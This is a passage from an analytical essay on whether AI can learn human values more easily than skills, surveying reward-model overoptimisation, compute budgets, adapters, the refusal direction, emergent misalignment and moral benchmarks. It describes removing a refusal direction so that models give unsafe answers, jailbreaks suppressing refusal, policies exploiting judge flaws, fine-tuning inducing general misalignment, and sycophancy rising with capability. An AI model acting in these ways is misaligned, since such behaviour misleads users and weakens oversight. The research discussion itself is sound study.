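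Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's own score kept improving.

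They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which gives the distance between the model's new probabilities for its answers and its old ones. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the judge scores highest, which gives a KL of about ln n − 1 when n is large. For this method the gold reward R followed a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL:

R = d(α − βd)

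The constants α and β depend on the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the judge picks the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls to 0.8 when the judge picks from 24 million, about the same as when the judge picks from six.

Part of the shortfall comes from random noise in the judge's scores. If a score is the true reward plus noise of equal size, about half of any high score is noise. But noise of this kind would only slow the rise in gold reward. Because gold reward falls, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also contribute, such as noise with a different distribution or answers that exploit the judge's flaws.

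Bigger judges and more data both helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were hardly better than chance. Another result is more encouraging for Millidge, who worried about a policy with much more representational power than its judge. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion. But the experiment compared only two policy sizes and used a network in place of people, so it is weak reassurance about systems far more capable than their overseers.

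*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate judge, such as direct preference optimisation. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length.

How much more human feedback would help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit in a simplified model where each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

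gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1, the most generous case, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. Doubling the 4.2σ gain would take about 650 trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and the results closely matched the predicted shape.

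The proof assumes that the policy starts with no information about which answers are good, but a pre-trained model already has a great deal. The limit is therefore best read as a limit on what the comparisons add. It also applies to any skill that a learned judge has to score. It does not apply to skills with a mechanical checker, so by this measure judging stays reliable under optimization pressure for mathematics but not for good conduct.

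### What developers have spent

The best-known compute figures for preference training are now old. They come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, so together they used less than 2 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

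Training the judge took even less computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training on the human comparisons took about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's pre-training. But that estimate is for a judge with 6 billion parameters, and it leaves out the pre-training of the underlying model. Pre-training a GPT-3 model of that size on the usual 300 billion words and word-pieces takes about 10^22 operations, over 4,000 times as many as turning it into a judge. Millidge is correct that reward models are small additions to large models, but the 10^22 operations are needed to train the large model.

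Spending on reinforcement learning has since grown enormously, mostly for reasoning, coding and other skills.

| System | What the figure covers | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Demonstrations and preference training | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | More than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | All post-training | More than 100% |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the middle figure as a share of cost. The last figure comes from *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), in which Cursor, a coding-tool company, reports scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model. Cursor gives no absolute numbers, and its coding model may not be typical.

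None of these shares can be split cleanly between values and skills. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained reasoning, tool use and "human alignment" in a single reinforcement-learning stage. Its successor, V4, replaced that stage with learning from the outputs of specialist models, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) proposes that developers report what share of the total compute goes to generating attempts, updating the model and running the judge, which would at least show how much compute judging takes.

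A training stage's share of operations can also differ from its share of the cost, because some stages use chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that pre-training uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 per cent. At 25 and 10 per cent, reinforcement learning with a tenth as many operations as pre-training would cost a quarter as much.

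### What a small budget can mean

Training InstructGPT on human preferences took under 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Preferences may be easy to learn, or the model may already have had the concepts, so that a little training was enough to bring them out. OpenAI's researchers found that this training did more to make the model helpful than a 100-fold increase in size.

Low spending on training can reflect low effort as well as an easy task. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cited an estimate that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement-learning phase of its reasoning model R1, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pre-training. That low figure didn't mean there was little left to gain, as Cursor's coding model kept improving when the company scaled up this phase. The best share of compute for reinforcement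 learning also depends on the total budget. In small-scale experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the most efficient share for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share rises and later falls, even though the task stays the same.

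A low standard would also produce a small compute budget. The people who labelled InstructGPT's answers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and the finished model would usually follow an instruction even if the result could cause harm in the real world. Its compute budget was enough to produce answers that a few dozen contractors tended to prefer, which is far below the standard Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

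Developers may also stop preference training early because of over-optimisation, even if values are not easy to learn. More compute can keep improving a model trained against a mechanical checker, but when a model trains against a learned judge, the gold reward peaks and then falls. A developer would therefore stop near the peak, however far the model still is from what people want. To tell whether ease of learning or over-optimisation explains the early stop, a developer would have to use ten or a hundred times more compute on preference training, improve the judge along with it, and have people who played no part in the training assess the result.

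## Representational dimension: how many directions or parameters are involved

Preference training took little compute for InstructGPT partly because it adjusted an existing network. Representational dimension measures how large such an adjustment has to be, or how much of the network's activity is needed to make a judgment. The numbers can be very small for both judgments and skills, and they depend heavily on what researchers count.

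### Probes, steering directions, adapters and intrinsic dimension

As a language model processes a passage, each layer turns every word into a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. A list of 4,096 activations is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe multiplies each of a network's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If three activations are (2, 1, −1) and the weights are (1, −2, −3), the total is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, so a probe with a threshold of 1 outputs "yes". Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples without changing the network.

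A steering direction changes the activations. While the model runs, a researcher adds a multiple of a fixed list v to them:

h′ = h + αv

With h = (2, 1, −1), v = (0, 1, 1) and α = 2, the new activations h + αv are (2, 3, 1), and every later layer computes from them. The researcher can train v or compute it by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set.

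An adapter changes the network's parameters. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains a change to it:

W′ = W + BA

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of the resulting change is a multiple of A. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a change with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Specifying an unrestricted change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 change takes 8,192.

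Intrinsic dimension counts how many independent adjustments a task requires. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, explain it with a list of 1,000 numbers whose first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. The list is long, but it has to meet only ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. For a real network they freeze the starting parameters θ₀ and a random matrix P, and train only a short list z of d numbers:

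θ = θ₀ + Pz

They raise d until the network reaches 90 per cent of the performance it gets when all its parameters can change. A network with 199,210 parameters needed a d of about 750 to reach that level on handwritten digit recognition. In 2020, Aghajanyan and co-authors applied the method to language models, using the pre-trained weights as θ₀.

Li and colleagues used this count to compare different kinds of tasks. They estimated that balancing a pole is 100 times easier than recognising digits, and that playing the video game Pong from the screen is about as hard as sorting small photographs into ten classes. Researchers could in principle use the same count to compare moral judgement with mathematics.

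But the number depends on more than the task. Li and colleagues set their threshold at 90 per cent of full performance because the number of dimensions needed to match full performance varied widely and could come close to the network's whole parameter count. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the usual estimate depends on the chosen tolerance and the training algorithm. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) obtained a figure an order of magnitude lower by choosing the trained directions from the course of training instead of at random.

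The wording of the training data can matter even more. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3 4B on the same school mathematics problems with solutions written in 14 styles. For each style, they looked for the smallest adapter that reached the same training accuracy. Solutions written as code needed about 1.5 million trained parameters. Bare answers without working needed 5.2 billion, which is more than the model has, because a full-rank adapter stores two matrices for each one it changes. Inserting two irrelevant steps into short explanations raised the figure from 3.9 million to 533 million. Prasad and colleagues treat only the ordering of the styles as meaningful. Someone who compared bare moral verdicts with worked mathematical solutions could easily end up measuring the difference in writing style.

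### Small judges on large networks

Millidge's first argument starts from the size of reward models. A reward model is often a large language model with one new layer on top, which turns the activations h at the end of an answer into a score:

score = w·h + b

A scoring layer that takes 4,096 activations as input has 4,097 parameters. Adding it to a network with 7 billion parameters adds about one parameter for every 1.7 million already there. The argument is that judging must be easy because developers get useful scores from so small a layer.

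The layer is small because it reads features that the network underneath has already learned. The same 4,097 numbers on top of a network with random weights would judge badly because they would have few useful features to read. The layer's size therefore measures C(judging | M), how much must be added to a pre-trained model M for it to judge. Comparing that with the size of the whole model that writes the answers sets a conditional measure for values against an unconditional measure for skills. Writing also ends in a linear layer, which multiplies h by a matrix to score each word in the vocabulary, so ending in a linear layer does not show that a task is easy.

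A fairer comparison gives skills the same head start, and several groups have now done this for mathematical reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 1 per cent to 70 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when they trained all its parameters. The vectors contain about 131,000 parameters, or 0.0016 per cent of the model's total. Results on the harder MATH test were more mixed. After training on MATH problems, the model scored 22 per cent with steering vectors and 27 per cent with full training. After training only on GSM8K, it scored 23 per cent on MATH with steering vectors and 17 per cent with full training.

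Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. The adapter had less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model it changed, and recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning on three tests. On a set of competition problems, it raised the model's score from 23 to 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for full fine-tuning. They studied only one model, mostly on mathematics.

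The 13-number result that Morris and colleagues reported for school mathematics extends to harder problems. With 196 trained numbers, their 7-billion-parameter model kept 87 per cent of the average gain on six tests. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to approach their best performance, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models.

Small parameter counts such as these 131,000 do not show that mathematics is simple, just as the reward model's 4,097 do not show that judging is simple. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs, so that only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence for this. The steering vector in the last layer mostly affected the first word of the answer, making openings like "To" and "Step"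 more likely. A model that can already do the arithmetic may need little more than a push to show its working.

### The refusal direction

Researchers had found a very small count for one safety behaviour before most of the reasoning results appeared. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted chat models' average activations on harmless instructions from their average on harmful ones. This gives a direction r, which the researchers scaled to length 1 and removed from the activations at every layer and every word:

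h′ = h − (h·r)r

For example, removing the direction r = (0, 1, 0) from (2, 1, −1) gives (2, 0, −1). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

That result shows that one direction can switch refusal on and off, but not how much computation the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Similarly, the number of wires running to a fire alarm's bell doesn't tell us how hard it is to detect smoke.

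*Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across many languages, summarises two later findings that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and co-authors found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and co-authors found one direction for harmfulness and a separate one for refusal. Some prompts that trick a model into complying suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. If so, the single direction found in 2024 links the model's judgment of harm to its action, while the judgment itself is represented elsewhere, which corresponds to the difference between judging by values and adopting them.

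*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between more correct refusals and more incorrect ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the kinds share. Refusal therefore involves several directions, though they affect this trade-off almost as a single direction would.

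Refusal is also a small part of what people value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and computed a direction for each by contrasting answers that support it with answers that oppose it. They then fine-tuned models on single values and measured how behavior on the others changed. Similarity between two values' directions predicted this carry-over with a rank correlation of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions.

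Models from different developers also had much the same pattern of similarities, with an average correlation of 0.84. That fits the optimists' view that pre-training on human text gives models a shared set of value concepts. It also means that a developer cannot adjust one value and expect the others to stay the same.

### One direction, many possible thresholds

Even a perfectly chosen direction needs a threshold, and changing that one number can greatly change which requests a system blocks. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average along some direction and harmful ones score 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between them, at 1.5, lets through 6.7 per cent of harmful requests and blocks 6.7 per cent of harmless ones. Letting through only one harmful request in 1,000 requires lowering the threshold to about −0.1, which blocks 54 per cent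 of harmless requests.

That number also has to be accurate. Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1 cuts the missed dangers to 2.3 per cent but raises the false alarms to 16 per cent. Counting dimensions ignores this precision, and a single number with enough decimal places can encode a book. Li and colleagues say that their method reduces how many numbers a network needs, not how many bits each number takes. In one test by Morris and colleagues, 32-bit numbers did better than 16-bit ones even after accounting for their doubled size, which suggests that precision is worth the extra bits when there are only a few numbers to set.

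Probes can also succeed without finding the concept they seem to detect. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit any labels on almost any set of 4,097 examples, and on 8,194 examples it can fit half of all possible labellings. Perfect accuracy on 4,000 training sentences labelled ethical or unethical is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the probe has found a concept of ethics.

Testing on new sentences helps but may not be enough. If a dataset covers 50 topics and every sentence about a topic has the same verdict, a probe can learn which topics are bad and score well on new sentences about them. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in 2019 that checks for this. The researcher gives each topic a random verdict, trains the same probe on those verdicts, and compares its accuracy with that on the real ones. If the two are close, the result mainly shows that the probe can memorise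 a list of topics. Voita and Titov's random part-of-speech tags were a control of this kind, and a claim that moral verdicts are easier to read from a network than correct proofs would need a control for each.

### What a change to the output layer recovers

The clearest evidence that values need less change than skills comes from an experiment that changed only the last layer of a model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) started with pre-trained LLaMA2 models and the chat versions Meta made from them. They froze every layer of the pre-trained model except the last, which turns activations into a score for each possible next word, and trained a change to that layer to match the chat model's predictions as closely as possible. The altered model could therefore choose different words but could not process the text differently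 before choosing.

| Model | School mathematics | Toxicity score (lower is better) | Harm score (lower is better) | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pre-trained | 3.7% | 0.77 | 3.84 | 34% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 23.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 13B, pre-trained | 6.6% | 0.85 | 4.34 | 23% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 55% |
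| 13B, chat version | 32.4% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 71% |

The new output layer recovered all of the chat version's gains on harm and toxicity, and an average of 58 per cent of its gain on mathematics. In one example, the model with the new layer laid out a bakery bill step by step, exactly as the chat version did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat and pre-trained models differed most in the first ten or so words of an answer, and the new layer closed nearly all of that gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly changes style, while reasoning needs deeper changes.

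By this measure, values are simpler than skills. But the safety test contains only harmful questions, so a model can pass by opening every answer with a refusal, while passing a mathematics test requires getting every later step right. This difference between the tests may explain much of the gap, even if values and skills as such don't differ. The safety test also doesn't measure whether a model refuses too much.

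The ranking also depends on which parts of the model the experimenter allows to change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the output-layer method on Olmo3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores on GSM8K, and that its results were far from the best they had found with other methods. They compare the method to probing and see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it.

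An unrestricted change to the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 has 4,096 × 32,000 parameters, about 131 million. The steering vectors that took Llama-3.1-8B to 70 per cent on GSM8K had a thousandth as many and recovered 92 per cent of the gain from full training. The two models and training methods differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a tiny change spread across all the layers can recover most of a mathematical gain that a much larger change in the last layer misses, so how deep mathematics looks depends on which layers can change.

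### General and narrow misalignment

None of these counts shows which of two behaviours training would produce if both fitted the data. An experiment on bad medical advice comes closer to showing this. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject often makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why the model doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice.

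They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. When a sixth of the data was bad advice, the model still became generally misaligned. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent that, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

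Adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine did produce a narrow version. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The experiments used matching pairs of narrow and general models in three forms: a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

They compared the pairs on efficiency, meaning how low the training loss gets for a given overall size of change to the parameters. Rescaling each change to many sizes, they found that the narrow solution usually needed a larger change to do its best, and that even its best was worse than the general solution's. For stability, they mixed each trained change x with random noise y at right angles to it:

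x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. Loss on the training data rose faster for the narrow solution in every form. When training continued without the penalty, a narrow model drifted back to general misalignment.

Each narrow solution had the same rank as its general counterpart, so counting dimensions would not have revealed this difference. Training tended toward the general solution because it fitted the data better with a smaller and more stable change.

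A model that is bad at everything fits the medical examples better than one that is bad only at medicine. One explanation, from the discussion of the result, is that the narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and training penalises the check's failures heavily. Say the general model gives each word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per word. The narrow model gives 0.6 when its check works, but 0.001 in the 5 per cent of cases where it fails. Its average loss is about 1.2 bits, so it fits the examples worse overall despite doing better 95 per cent of the time. A critic replied that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could err on the side of treating a question as medical. Another participant was not very surprised by the result. A language model had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly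 misaligned, which the participant took as evidence that a few "bits of personality" are enough to produce such answers. On this view, a model learns a change of personality more easily than a rule with a condition.

This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over values. It supports Pope's view that a system which already has value concepts can easily come to act on them, since a few thousand examples on one subject changed the model's conduct on many. But the model's conduct changed for the worse. A broad distinction between good and bad conduct makes either kind easy to adopt, much as short descriptions can specify reversed preferences as well as ordinary ones.

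It is still unclear how far to trust the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules on a narrow dataset and found no strong run that behaved better in general while fitting the data equally well, which agrees with the finding that training favours the general solution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

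## Benchmark saturation: how early a test is passed

Bits, examples, compute and parameters are hard to measure, whereas anyone can look up when machines passed a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For a benchmark B and a target score s, define

T(B, s) = the earliest date on which some system scores at least s on B

A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score so close to the highest achievable mark that the differences between them are no bigger than chance would produce. Suppose a test has 43 problems and a system has a 95 per cent chance of solving each one. On most attempts it will score between 88 and 100 per cent, so the test cannot separate it from a slightly better system.

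When systems pass a test depends on developers' effort as well as the test's difficulty, so the test they pass earlier isn't necessarily the simpler one. If a test takes C units of some resource to pass, and developers supply R units a year, systems will pass it after C/R years. Suppose a test of moral judgement takes 100 units and developers supply 50 a year, while a test of another skill takes 60 units and they supply 10 a year. Systems will pass the moral test in two years and the other in six, although the other skill is simpler. Pre-training supplies a lot of the resources needed to learn value concepts.

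### The order in which children learn

Millidge applies this inference to children, and Pope and Belrose apply it to human values that nearly everyone shares. But by the age of four, nearly every child can also hold a conversation and recognise a dog from any angle, years before learning algebra. If early learning were a sign of simplicity, machines should also have managed conversation and vision before algebra.

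Machines went in nearly the opposite order. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from a standard work of mathematical logic, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Machines did not match people at sorting photographs of everyday objects until the mid-2010s, and fluent, open-ended conversation came later. Mindplex's *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well* notes that many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected algebra and chess to be harder for machines than a child's common sense or walking down a street. It says this was partly because experts misjudged how much complex unconscious work the mind does.

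A child's brain also starts with a great deal already in place. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes leans towards the view that people are kind and fit into their culture mainly because of innate drives. Crediting parents for this sounds to him almost as absurd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts.

The fact that nearly everyone shares something isn't good evidence that it is simple either, because people can inherit complicated things. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or roughly 775 megabytes at two bits each, and nearly all of it is the same in everyone. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* guesses that a description of human values would take less than a gigabyte. If that is right, an AI could learn what human values are, but people still couldn't easily write them down as a goal.

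The claim that children grasp right and wrong before physics also compares everyday morality with a school subject. Children learn everyday physics early too. In a 1980s experiment, five-month-old infants looked longer when a screen seemed to rotate through the space that a solid box occupied. People also learn to handle hard ethical questions late, if at all. Few ten-year-olds could work out how a hospital should ration a scarce drug, and adults who have thought about it for years disagree. If we compare everyday morality with everyday physics, and advanced ethics with advanced physics, it isn't clear that morality comes first.

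Networks trained on human text pick up everyday moral judgement early, so a defender of the argument could fairly reply that they are in a better position than the early programs, which were written by hand. But then the order in which these networks learn things depends on what people have written most about, and the childhood argument adds little.

### Moral questions and research mathematics

*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most language models from around 2023 gave the common-sense answer in clear moral cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. In ambiguous cases, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models were uncertain, though a few large proprietary ones shared clear preferences.

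Hard mathematics was far beyond them. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Even when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved only about 5 per cent of it. The first and last scores in the table come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the second and third come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

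| System | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch, July 2025 | Original 50 problems | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 48 problems | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 problems | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected set of 43 problems | 97.6% |

Tier 4 went from almost entirely unsolved to saturated in about 14 months. Epoch AI declared it saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

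Someone who applied the inference in 2023 would have concluded that values were far simpler than mathematics. They would have been right about which of these two tests would be saturated first, but the gap turned out to be about three years. The order also depends on which tests are compared. Pocket calculators could pass any test of long division half a century before a language model gave sensible moral advice. Some moral tests are harder than deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian, and the best models of 2025 did not come close to saturating them.

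Whether a model has passed a test by a given date can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and got a near-perfect score with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure, 99.9 per cent, in its claim that the model "saturates" the test.

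### What a ceiling reflects besides difficulty

Scores can level off because systems have mastered a skill, but also for other reasons, such as the disagreement among people that limits scores on any value task. Suppose each question in a moral test takes its official answer from one person, and 85 people in 100 would give the majority answer. A system that always gives the majority answer will score about 85 per cent, and no honest system can do better. Someone who doesn't know about the disagreement will think that models still have 15 points to gain.

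Test designers often raise the highest achievable score by removing questions on which people disagree, but this also removes most of the hard moral cases. A model can then score nearly 100 per cent because the remaining questions are mostly easy.

Faulty questions can also lower the highest score a system can reach. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems in which a system has to repair code so that it passes certain tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a programmer who solved everything correctly in her own way might score as little as 84 per cent.

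The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination raises scores, because a model can remember the expected solution to a problem that it couldn't otherwise solve. A score of 90 per cent on a test with both faults might mean that a model programs very well, or that it remembers the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

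FrontierMath has had both problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42 per cent of problems across all tiers. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58 per cent on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 per cent would have been about two-thirds of the possible score. This is an extreme case, because the 42 per cent is not specific to Tier 4 and some of the errors may not have affected the answer. The last jump in the table is still probably partly due to the corrections. The rise from 13 to 38 per cent is not, because both systems were tested on a set of 48 problems.

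Contamination was a worry because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI checked for it by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's results on those problems with its results on the other 20, which OpenAI cannot see. The model solved about 7 of the 28 (25 per cent) and about 11 of the 20 (55 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and contamination would have favoured the problems OpenAI could see. On the easier tiers the model did better on the problems OpenAI could see (52 against 42 per cent), but that difference was not significant either.

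The choice of questions probably matters most for comparing values with skills. When a mathematics test saturates, mathematicians can write a harder one, because a hard problem can still have a definite answer. As moral questions get harder, people stop agreeing on the answers, so a test that needs an answer key cannot include the disputed ones. Such a test can only be as hard as the hardest question on which people still agree. Early saturation shows that the agreed questions are easy, but not how hard the disputed ones are.

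### Ethics scores and general ability

A moral test might also saturate early because it measures the same thing as other tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this across 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capabilities score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their ranking on this score, with a correlation of 100 per cent meaning identical rankings.

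| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Producing answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. Scores on ETHICS therefore correlated more closely with general capability than the capability tests typically did with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety, which they call "safetywashing".

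The same correlation gives some reason for optimism. If moral knowledge improves whenever capability does, I would grant that at least this part of alignment keeps up. But the correlation isn't evidence that moral knowledge is simpler to learn. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on ethics and 5, 10 and 20 on mathematics. The rankings match perfectly, and they would match just as well if the two sets of scores were swapped.

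The negative figures in the table are more troubling. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, so the more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They suggest that tests of ethical knowledge may differ in this way from tests of how a model tends to behave (its propensity), but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each test. Their models are from 2024 or earlier.

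### Grading the reasoning

A model can give the right verdict for a bad reason, so *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning behind the verdict. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about advising a person and some about an AI acting by itself. An expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma, 23,018 in all, and a second expert reviewed them. A criterion might be that the model identifies a particular person's interests or explains how it weighed two conflicting duties. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful.

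This avoids having to agree on an answer. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. The highest possible mark, 1, may be the wrong target, because careful experts writing about 500 words scored only a little over half of it.

The 14 models in the study did best at avoiding harmful advice, where they satisfied an average of 81 per cent of the criteria. They did worst at reasoning logically about how different considerations bear on each other, at 48 per cent. (The text of the paper gives lower averages, 77.5 and 41.5, but the individual models' scores average 81 and 48.) The 81 per cent may overstate the models' ability, because a model satisfies a criterion about something to avoid by not doing it, so an empty answer would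 satisfy all such criteria.

Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no relationship with scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The correlations ran from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bigger models were often no better than smaller ones from the same company. This looks like the opposite of the result for ETHICS, but the two studies differ in several ways. *MoReBench* mostly graded the models' written reasoning, and some companies release only a summary of that reasoning. Longer reasoning also meets more criteria, and smaller models tended to write more. When *MoReBench* corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. The automatic grader scored about 76 out of 100 for matching a human expert's grades.

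So the study is weak evidence that moral reasoning is a separate ability from mathematics. It is better evidence that passing a test of moral verdicts doesn't mean a model reasons well about hard cases. The models it tested are at least a generation old, so GPT-6 Astra may score differently.

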